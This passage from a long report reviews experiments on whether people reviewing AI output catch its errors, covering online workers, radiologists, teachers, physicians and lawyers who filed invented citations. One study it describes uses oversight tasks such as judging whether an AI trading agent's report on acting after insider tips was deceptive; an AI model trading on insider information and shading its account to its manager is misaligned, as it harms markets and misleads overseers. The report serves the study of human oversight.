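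A more accurate model doesn't make anyone accountable for an unreviewed case, and it can't use a symptom that nobody asked the patient about. Its mistakes are also harder to study because they are rarer. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often the clinician and the model are wrong on the same case, and reject a model whose errors overlap too much with the clinician's. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and model with fully independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000. They also warn that a model can improve on average while its remaining errors shift towards the cases clinicians get wrong. Giving those cases to a clinician would then achieve little.

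## How often people catch the model's errors

A reviewer can correct a model's mistake only if she wouldn't make the same mistake herself, and only if reading the model's answer doesn't change her mind. Supporters of qualified review expect both conditions to hold often enough to justify her time. People who would remove the reviewer doubt this, and can cite trials in which the model did better alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues tested the two conditions separately in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026).

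The 416 participants, recruited through the site Prolific, answered 3,957 questions. Each question got nine answers, for a total of 35,613: three from people working alone, three from people with one kind of help from a model, and three from people with another kind. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

The questions came from eight datasets and resembled the work of overseeing AI systems. People had to decide, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers chose tasks that had reliable reference answers and were difficult for models (a model scored below 70% in screening). They compared people with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

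### Similar scores, different mistakes

People working alone answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and Sonnet answered 65.3%, but they often got different questions right:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always picked the right answer when either the model or the person had it would score 78.0%. A second model would have helped less than people did. On the 3,163 questions that the researchers held back for testing, perfect selection between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 79.1% between Sonnet and people. The first condition therefore held fairly often, even though the people were online workers with no special qualification.

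They answered without seeing Sonnet's answers, so they weren't reviewing them. If a deployer replaced all of Sonnet's answers with theirs, that would correct about 37% of its errors (12.7 of 34.7 percentage points) and replace about 24% of its right answers with wrong ones (15.5 of 65.3). At those rates, replacement reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than 39% of the time, and Sonnet was wrong 34.7% of the time.

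A deployer with one reviewer per output should expect a lower rate than this. On questions about different cultures, groups of three were right 71% of the time, compared with 60% for individuals.

### Fewer corrections with the model's help

In one form of help, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The screen showed them in random order and hid the model's confidence, to avoid pushing people towards the answer with the highest confidence. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person, who could edit anything.

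Overall accuracy barely moved, but accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong fell sharply:

| | Right when the model was wrong | Wrong when the model was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | about 24% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 20.6% | about 16% | 61.7% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | about 22% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 21.8% | about 11% | 64.5% |

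The fall barely shows in the average because people gained about as many correct answers where Sonnet was right as they lost where it was wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet gets 653 right and 347 wrong. People working alone are right on 498 of the 653 and 127 of the 347. With Sonnet's candidates, they are right on about 546 and 71. They gain 48 correct answers and lose 56, so their score drops by less than a percentage point. The deployer already had the 48 correct answers from Sonnet, but it could have got the 56 corrections only from people.

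How much this matters depends on how the deployer uses people's answers. If people decide every case, they can make up for catching fewer of the model's errors by overriding fewer of its correct answers. Groups with Gemini's help scored 64.5%, slightly above the 63.4% that Gemini scored alone. But people who always copied the model's answers would match its score, and the deployer would still have to pay their wages. If the deployer sends people only the cases where it suspects the model is wrong, their accuracy on the model's errors is almost all that matters.

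One question shows how Sonnet's help could mislead people. An AI trading agent had bought shares after repeated insider tips. It told its manager that it had not acted directly on the tips but had considered them. According to the reference answer, this message was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tips' role. All three people who worked alone agreed. Sonnet gave a reason for each possible answer, and all three people who saw its response chose "deceptive", though less confidently than those who had worked alone.

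When Sonnet favoured a wrong candidate and another was right, people picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the questions about users' preferences. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet favoured, so they were probably responding to the reasons it gave. Gemini's method often left people little to work out for themselves. On the cultural questions, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

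Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't show the help caused the fall. They collected the three sets of answers in separate studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of randomly assigning people to them. The models that gave the help had no web search, but those that supplied the comparison answers for two of the datasets did. On one of those two, a set of factual questions, people with Sonnet's candidates scored 26 points lower than people alone, and poor advice may explain much of that gap. On a small set of questions about bias and fairness, people with either kind of help scored more than 30 points higher than people alone.

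### Choosing between the two answers

If people and models make different mistakes, a deployer might collect an answer from each and choose between them. Shi and colleagues tried three rules for choosing. The first was to take whichever answer had the higher confidence. The second was to take people's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The third was to use both confidences to estimate who was more likely to be right.

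They tested these rules in 260 configurations, which varied the dataset, the measure of confidence and the kind of help people had. Even with the best rule for each configuration, chosen after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. In one of the modest successes, taking the more consistent of Sonnet's and unaided people's answers scored 67.9% across all the test questions. This was above Sonnet's 67.0% but 11 points short of perfect selection.

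The rules failed mainly because confidence is a weak guide to who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sonnet also gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 household tasks that the robot should have refused. People got these tasks right, but a rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's answers.

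A clue specific to the task sometimes worked better. Each cultural question had four proposed answers, usually only one of them true. When Sonnet marked several as true and either it or the people got the question right, the people were right in 96 of 119 cases. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 of 153. A deployer could turn this into a simple rule, but the researchers found the pattern by looking through the results afterwards, and it wouldn't help judge deception.

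This kind of division also works less well when people have help from the model. By every measure, Sonnet's confidence on the trading agent's message was low enough to send the message to a person. People working alone would have corrected the error, but people who saw Sonnet's candidates would have repeated it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with different tasks, gave similar results. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. When the model was unsure, showing people its two best answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of that gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and little came from their overriding wrong ones.

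*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a counterexample from a fact-checking task. Combining people's ratings with a model's, based on the model's confidence, worked better than using either alone. People also relied on the model more appropriately when it showed them search results and evidence without its own verdict. Both kinds of help in the 2026 experiment gave people the model's conclusions, so that design, rather than help in general, may have caused the drop in corrections.

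### When a combination beats the better partner

Those studies covered a few models and mostly online workers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to look for a wider pattern. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Few of the systems were generative.

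To compare experiments that scored performance differently, they expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The dermatology physicians described earlier showed the same pattern.

The average combines two opposite results. When people did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed the people by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these people were in effect reviewers.

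Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. The AI was equally accurate on both, and the participants came from the same pool:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong about it. People who could barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the data. It supports review by people who know more than the model and counts against review by people who know less, and more reviewers will know less than the model as models improve.

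The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of options. Their results were significantly better when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but only 34 results concerned creative tasks, and the average gain over the better partner in those could have been due to chance. Reviewing a clinic's summary involves both kinds of task, because the locum decides whether to accept it and may then rewrite it.

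Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. The analysis draws on 420 papers that barely overlap with the earlier set. People with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't include a test of the AI by itself. Removing the outliers reduced the loss to 0.20.

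*AutoAnalysis* also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, both analyses suggest that having a person redo or approve the AI's whole decision is one of the less promising ways to combine the two.

Neither average shows how much of the loss came from missed errors and how much from false overrides.

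### Errors a reader can look up

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did count them separately. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A sentence above each table gave a figure, "according to the AI", for one year and one category of emissions, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on this task. The evidence and the rules for what counted were always on the same screen.

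How often people noticed an error depended heavily on its type:

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of errors noticed |
|---|---|
| A wrong digit | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Readers can find the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with a cell in the table. To find the third, they have to understand what the table means. Lack of this knowledge also led them to reject correct output. Only 21% recognised that one suggestion was right when judging it required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity. The study had no group without suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better by reading the tables unaided.

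Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, unlike the extra pay in the maze experiments described earlier. Half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. This extra work led them to reject fewer wrong suggestions (a lower catch rate) and fewer right ones (a lower false-override rate). Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

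Workers' attitudes to AI were the best predictor of their performance. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey on those attitudes a week earlier. Those who viewed AI and automation more favourably missed more errors. The sceptics rejected more correct figures, but caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall.

This doesn't show that a deployer needs sceptical reviewers. Suspicion helped here because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong. With a more accurate model, the extra correct suggestions a sceptic rejects could easily outnumber the extra errors she catches. People who dislike AI can also still defer to it. In an experiment described in *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, teachers who disapproved of AI grading still corrected unfairly low grades less when they believed an algorithm had given them.

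### Fair and discriminatory advice

Some errors don't show up in any single case. If a hiring tool recommends a man over a woman, he may be the better candidate, and discrimination becomes visible only when the tool repeatedly favors men. EU law still relies partly on human oversight to prevent such discrimination, so researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university tested whether oversight works.

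*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both systems were statistical models that graded applicants, not language models.

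The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much weight the system gave to each characteristic. The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice.

Even when the system rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more money by consistently following either system than they did with their own choices. The researchers therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

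The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Deciding alone, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic system, they favoured men and Germans. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

For a deployer, this result is in some ways worse than blind trust. People who follow all advice at least benefit from the good advice. These professionals gave up most of that benefit, and the discriminatory system still influenced them. They had the supporting information they needed to tell the two systems apart, but it didn't make them more selective.

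### What would settle the question

These experiments and those in earlier sections give a wide range of catch rates:

| What people had to judge | Who judged it | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's summary of medical notes, without links to the notes | Mostly members of a hospital's patient council | 12.5% |
| The same summary, with links | The same people | 70% |
| Sonnet 4.6's candidate answers to hard questions | Groups of three online workers | 21% |
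| An emissions figure that broke the counting rules | Online workers | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout's answers on dermatology, with sources | Physicians | 34% |
| An emissions figure with a wrong digit | Online workers | 82% |

The experiments measured slightly different things. In the emissions study, for example, only half of the workers had to correct the wrong figure as well as spot it. But people caught most errors when they could check them in one place, and far fewer when they had to rely on knowledge or judgement. The medical summaries suggest that the deployer can change which situation the reader is in, because the links only made the right passage easier to find.

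If the clinic's model copies a dose wrongly and the locum has a link to the prescription, she has a good chance of noticing. She is much less likely to notice if the model describes a serious symptom as minor and she doesn't know the condition. A single catch rate for "the reviewer" would hide this difference, just as overall accuracy hid the lost corrections.

To find out whether people can correct a model's errors, researchers would have to randomly assign them to work alone, review the model's output, or see the evidence without the model's answer. All three groups would need the same cases, and the model should give the same answer to a case each time. The results would have to show separately how many errors people caught and how many right answers they wrongly changed. If the clinic's better model gets 2% of summaries wrong, a reviewer who catches 37% of the errors reduces the total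 only if she makes fewer than about 0.75% of the right summaries wrong. People wrongly changed a far larger share of Sonnet's and Gemini's right answers, though those questions were much harder than most summaries.

The share of wrong outputs in an experiment would also have to resemble the share in real use. Sonnet was wrong on about a third of its questions, and more than half of the emissions figures that counted were wrong. Reviewers who expect to find an error every few minutes may read differently from a locum who finds one a week. But realistic error rates require large experiments. At a 2% error rate, a thousand outputs contain about 20 errors, and if reviewers catch eight of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%.

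## Whether expertise protects the reader

Most of the people who missed errors in those experiments were online workers with no special knowledge of the task. A deployer that restricts output to qualified readers expects those readers to catch more. If a doctor catches no more errors in a clinic's summaries than a billing clerk would, requiring a doctor to review them doesn't make them more accurate, although the clinic may still want a reviewer who can take responsibility for the result.

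An expert reader may know enough medicine to recognise a wrong dose, or she may have used the model long enough to know where it fails. She may also have a strong reason to check the output, such as a licence she could lose, and people tend to assume that experts have a reason like this. A reader may have only some of these advantages. The clinic's locum knows medicine and has a licence, but she may have used the summariser for the first time this morning.

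### Teachers who could work out the right mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a marking task that required almost no knowledge of the subject. As mentioned earlier, the teachers corrected unfairly low grades less when they believed an algorithm had assigned them.

Each teacher saw one student's answers to five questions. A list beside them said which answers were correct, and somebody had supposedly already given the work 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8 and the mark was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so it deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. The researchers also varied at random whether the mark supposedly came from a colleague or an AI grader. The teachers then gave their own marks, which on average were this far from the deserved one:

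| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 3 points too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the remaining error on harsh marks by 0.3 points, or 22%. On lenient marks the label made no significant difference, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of the same size.

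The label mattered much less than the presence of a mark. The teachers removed only about half of the error in the harsh mark, whoever had supposedly given it, although they could have found the right mark by counting. Likewise, in an experiment cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by about as much when it supposedly came from a human expert as when it came from an AI system.

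Teachers deferred most to harsh AI marks if they were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their technical skills highly. The label made no clear difference for older teachers, science teachers and those with less education or technical confidence. Its effect didn't vary with years of teaching. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so they don't justify avoiding reviewers with postgraduate degrees. But the results count against assuming that people who are comfortable with technology will supervise it better.

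All the participants were teachers, so the study can't show whether they did better than other people would have. They also had little reason to be careful, since their marks didn't affect real students and the researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey, regardless of accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that people who have the knowledge to correct an error may still leave much of it in place.

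### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Reading a mammogram takes years to learn, so it is a better test of whether knowledge protects a reader. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting them. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

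| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by their shares of the 40 test images. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Expertise therefore protected radiologists from wrong suggestions without making them reject more of the right ones.

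The protection from experience was far from complete, since even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. Anyone who accepted every suggestion from the system would have scored 70% overall. The most experienced radiologists scored only slightly higher, and the other groups scored lower.

Experience also matters less as the system improves. If only 2% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the most experienced group would have led the least experienced by about 3 percentage points instead of nearly 10. A hospital might still pay for more experienced radiologists if that 3-point difference included missed cancers.

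The figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists make such mistakes at work, because a system in clinical use would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the radiologists with others working without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate even without AI.

In a smaller study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without prompts, and 39% when they had them. These professionals made the same kind of omission errors as Skitka's students, even though the task was part of their job.

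Less qualified readers seem more easily misled in other areas of medicine too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with wrong AI output. This supports giving the output to a specialist when a clinic has one, but doesn't show that the specialist will catch most errors.

### Physicians trained to use a language model

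A reader who knows both the subject and how AI fails might be better protected. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and could also consult their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

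| Average result | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the physicians did equally well on those, the group with the seeded errors diagnosed the other three correctly about 62% of the time. They did much worse than they would have with good advice, but still got most of the cases right. They may have noticed the errors or never opened the recommendations.

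The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, it can't show that training doesn't work, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of that. It does show that physicians with 20 hours of training can still be misled by a model's errors. The seeded errors were also far more frequent than a good late-2026 model's errors would be, and physicians who seldom see errors may be less alert to them.

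### Experts who underrate good advice

Qualified readers can also give too little weight to correct output. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone did much better than the physicians who could consult it. The gap doesn't show whether physicians distrust AI in particular or are slow to revise their opinions whatever the source.

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians, from about a fifth of the country's clinics, about fictional patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians made a diagnosis and chose a treatment. Some then received the result of a dipstick, a cheap and common urine test, while others received a prediction from an AI tool, and all of them decided again. The researchers made the two equally accurate, so a physician who cared only about accuracy would have given them equal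 weight.

The physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than in response to the dipstick. For example, if a positive dipstick would have raised a doctor's estimate from 50% to 70%, an equally informative AI prediction would have raised it to only about 62%.

Roughly a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. Their clinics used less technology than those of the other physicians, but Huang and colleagues found no such difference in clinical practice or prescribing. Unfamiliarity with technology therefore seems a more likely explanation than medical judgment.

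The physicians who did use the AI misread it in other ways. They treated positive and negative predictions as equally informative when they were not. If they saw the AI's prediction alongside another result that added nothing new, they counted the same information twice, much as the radiologists in the X-ray experiment did. These mistakes led them to prescribe more antibiotics with the AI than with the dipstick, so physicians who were sceptical of the tool did not prescribe more cautiously when they had it.

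These physicians gave AI too little weight while the Greek teachers deferred to it, but the two groups were making different comparisons. The teachers were comparing an AI grader with an unknown colleague, and the physicians were comparing a new tool with one they had used for years. A person can also underrate a system in general and still follow it when it is wrong. If a doctor gives the clinic's model half the weight it deserves on every summary, she will miss fewer of its errors but also reject more of its correct statements. To do better on both, she has to be able to tell which statements are wrong.

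This makes it hard to interpret the common finding that experts take less advice. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), for example, participants who had scored better on practice questions were less likely to adopt the AI's advice, by one of the two measures. They might have rejected only the bad advice, or good and bad advice alike. Dratsch's experiment is more informative because it reports results for right and wrong suggestions separately.

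### Members of the public with a chatbot

Even if expertise gives only partial protection, the largest trial on this point is discouraging for readers without it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were the patient at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action beforehand, and other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

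The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. People without a model could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
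|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| People without a model | Significantly more often than people with one | About as often as people with one |

The models lost most of their advantage in conversation, for two reasons. One was that participants often left out part of the scenario when they described the symptoms, though they had all of it in front of them. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Over the whole trial, the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they received the full scenario.

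Participants also chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than if they had picked at random. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final answers listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant.

Part of the problem was the models' advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A patient with no medical training has little chance of recognising that the second answer is dangerous. Participants sometimes steered a conversation away from a mistake, but not reliably.

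For open access, the most important comparison is with the people who had no model, and in this trial they did at least as well with a web search. Newer models may ask for missing symptoms and make clearer recommendations, but Bean and colleagues are unsure whether better models will lead real users to better decisions. When they replaced the participants with a model that played the patient, it did better than people, and its results were little help in predicting which scenarios people would find difficult.

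The trial had no group of doctors, so it doesn't directly measure what expertise adds. But medical knowledge should help with both failures, because a doctor knows which symptoms to mention and which suggestions fit them. The students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* diagnosed far more cases correctly with GPT-4o than without it. They evidently knew too little to diagnose most of the cases alone, but enough to make good use of the model. The two trials used different cases and asked different questions, so part of the difference in their results may be unrelated to medical training.

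### Lawyers who filed invented cases

The doctors in these trials knew that no patient would come to harm. Lawyers who file documents in court have real clients and face real penalties, and they already work under the kind of rule that supporters of qualified review want. They are trained to recognise a bad citation, have the authority to remove it, and are responsible for whatever they sign.

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The lawyers' subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT for research, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. They filed a document citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these decisions, the two lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had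 also invented. The judge wrote that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" in ensuring that their filings are accurate.

In an English claim against the London borough of Haringey, the claimant's lawyers cited five fictitious cases. The judge could not establish whether AI had produced them, but he referred the legal team to their regulators (New Law Journal, *Judge highlights perils of fake cases*, 2025). He was especially critical of the solicitors for calling the citations "cosmetic errors".

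Two judges then considered this case alongside another in the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). They decided that the two lawyers involved should not face contempt proceedings, but told the heads of barristers' chambers and the partners of law firms to take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone understands their duties when using AI, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). The court may ask in future whether those leaders did so. This gives some support to the view that an institution should answer for how its staff check their work.

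A lawyer who knows that a model makes mistakes may still not check its output. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft that a Louisiana lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

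### What the count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of these decisions, mainly cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By late November 2026 it contained 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

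The number of new cases is now falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. That totals 1,390, but the database has grown by 1,644 since mid-December 2025, so at least 250 of the additions were older cases he found late. The counts for recent quarters may therefore rise too. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Penalties have also risen. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) mentions an order for an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700. We can't tell from these figures how much higher penalties have contributed to the fall.

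Most of the cases involve people representing themselves. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), covers 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents and provisionally attributes 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers.

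The counts are not evidence that lawyers check better than the public, or that they check badly, as Lee says of his own figures, because nobody knows how many documents each group wrote with AI. Suppose lawyers had filed two million such documents and people representing themselves had filed 100,000. Then 800 cases against lawyers would be one in 2,500 documents, and 1,500 cases against the others would be one in 67. If the two totals were reversed, lawyers would have by far the worse record.

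The number of cases caught is also smaller than the number that occurred. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three likely reasons: many invented citations go unnoticed, courts don't mention all those they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to find. Charlotin himself told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

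The database shows that professionals can have a duty to check for years without all of them checking. It doesn't include the lawyers who looked up a citation because they feared a fine and then deleted it, since they never appear in a court decision. The duty may have prevented many more errors than it failed to prevent. But a deployer can't treat a reviewer's legal responsibility as evidence that she has read the output.

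### Which errors need an expert

Invented citations are a strange kind of professional failure because finding them takes no professional skill. Anyone can type a citation into a free search tool and see whether the case exists. Hicks lists which checks catch which errors in AI-written legal work, and most of them have a close equivalent at the clinic:

| Error in a legal document | What catches it | Similar error in a patient summary |
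|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Looking it up | A drug that appears nowhere in the notes |
| A real case that does not support the point | Reading the case carefully | A test result that does not support the stated diagnosis |
| A case that a later court overturned | A service that tracks later rulings | A prescription that a doctor has since stopped |
| A concession that harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | A serious symptom described as minor |

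A clerk with the patient's notes could catch an invented drug, and would probably do it better than a hurried doctor. But a reader needs medical knowledge to see that a diagnosis doesn't follow from a test, and may need to know the patient to see that a symptom matters. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments. If better models invent fewer cases but keep making errors like these, readers will need subject knowledge to catch more of the errors that remain.

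To protect the reader, expertise has to be in the right field. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians wrote treatment plans for 200 scenarios, then revised them after seeing an AI's recommendation. The share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The physicians left 22.1% of their plans unchanged for the kind of patient they usually see, but only 7.5% for patients who needed a specialist.

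The doctors were right to rely on the AI more outside their own field, where adherence doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. Overall, 25.5% of plans improved and only 3.0% got worse. But if the AI had made a serious mistake in a specialist case, doctors from outside that specialty would have been the least likely to reject it. These results suggest that a dermatologist reviewing a summary of heart treatment would correct less of it than a cardiologist would, even though both are licensed doctors.

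Doctors may have no advantage over lay people when their knowledge doesn't apply. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI sorted patients with a fictitious disease into those who would respond strongly to a treatment and those who would not. The classification was wrong. In the first experiment the treatment worked equally well in both groups, and in the second it didn't work in either. Doctors saw the patients' results but still judged that the treatment worked as the AI had predicted. Their answers closely resembled those of lay people in an earlier study. The doctors had no knowledge of the disease to draw on, and their medical training had not made them better at noticing that the evidence contradicted the AI.

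Experience with AI is harder to assess, because studies measure it in different ways. The Greek teachers rated their own technical skills, the Pakistani physicians took a course, and the Danish clinics had records of the technology they used. None of these shows whether someone has seen a particular model fail. A list of the last 50 mistakes made by the clinic's summariser would help the locum judge it more than general confidence with computers would.

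A licence is some evidence of a reader's medical knowledge and gives her a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make checking any quicker. Paying people for accuracy had mixed results in the experiments described earlier, so motive alone may not be enough. The clinic might do better to have a clerk check every drug and date against the notes, which would leave the doctor more of her four minutes for the diagnosis and anything the summary left out.

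## What readers are told about the system

The clinic could prepare its locum to read the summariser's output by printing "AI can make mistakes" at the foot of every page, explaining how a language model produces text, sending her on a course, or warning her that this model often muddles the order of events. All of these take little work, because nobody has to examine each summary. But the more general ones may only make her more suspicious of every statement, right or wrong.

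### Reminders that the model makes mistakes

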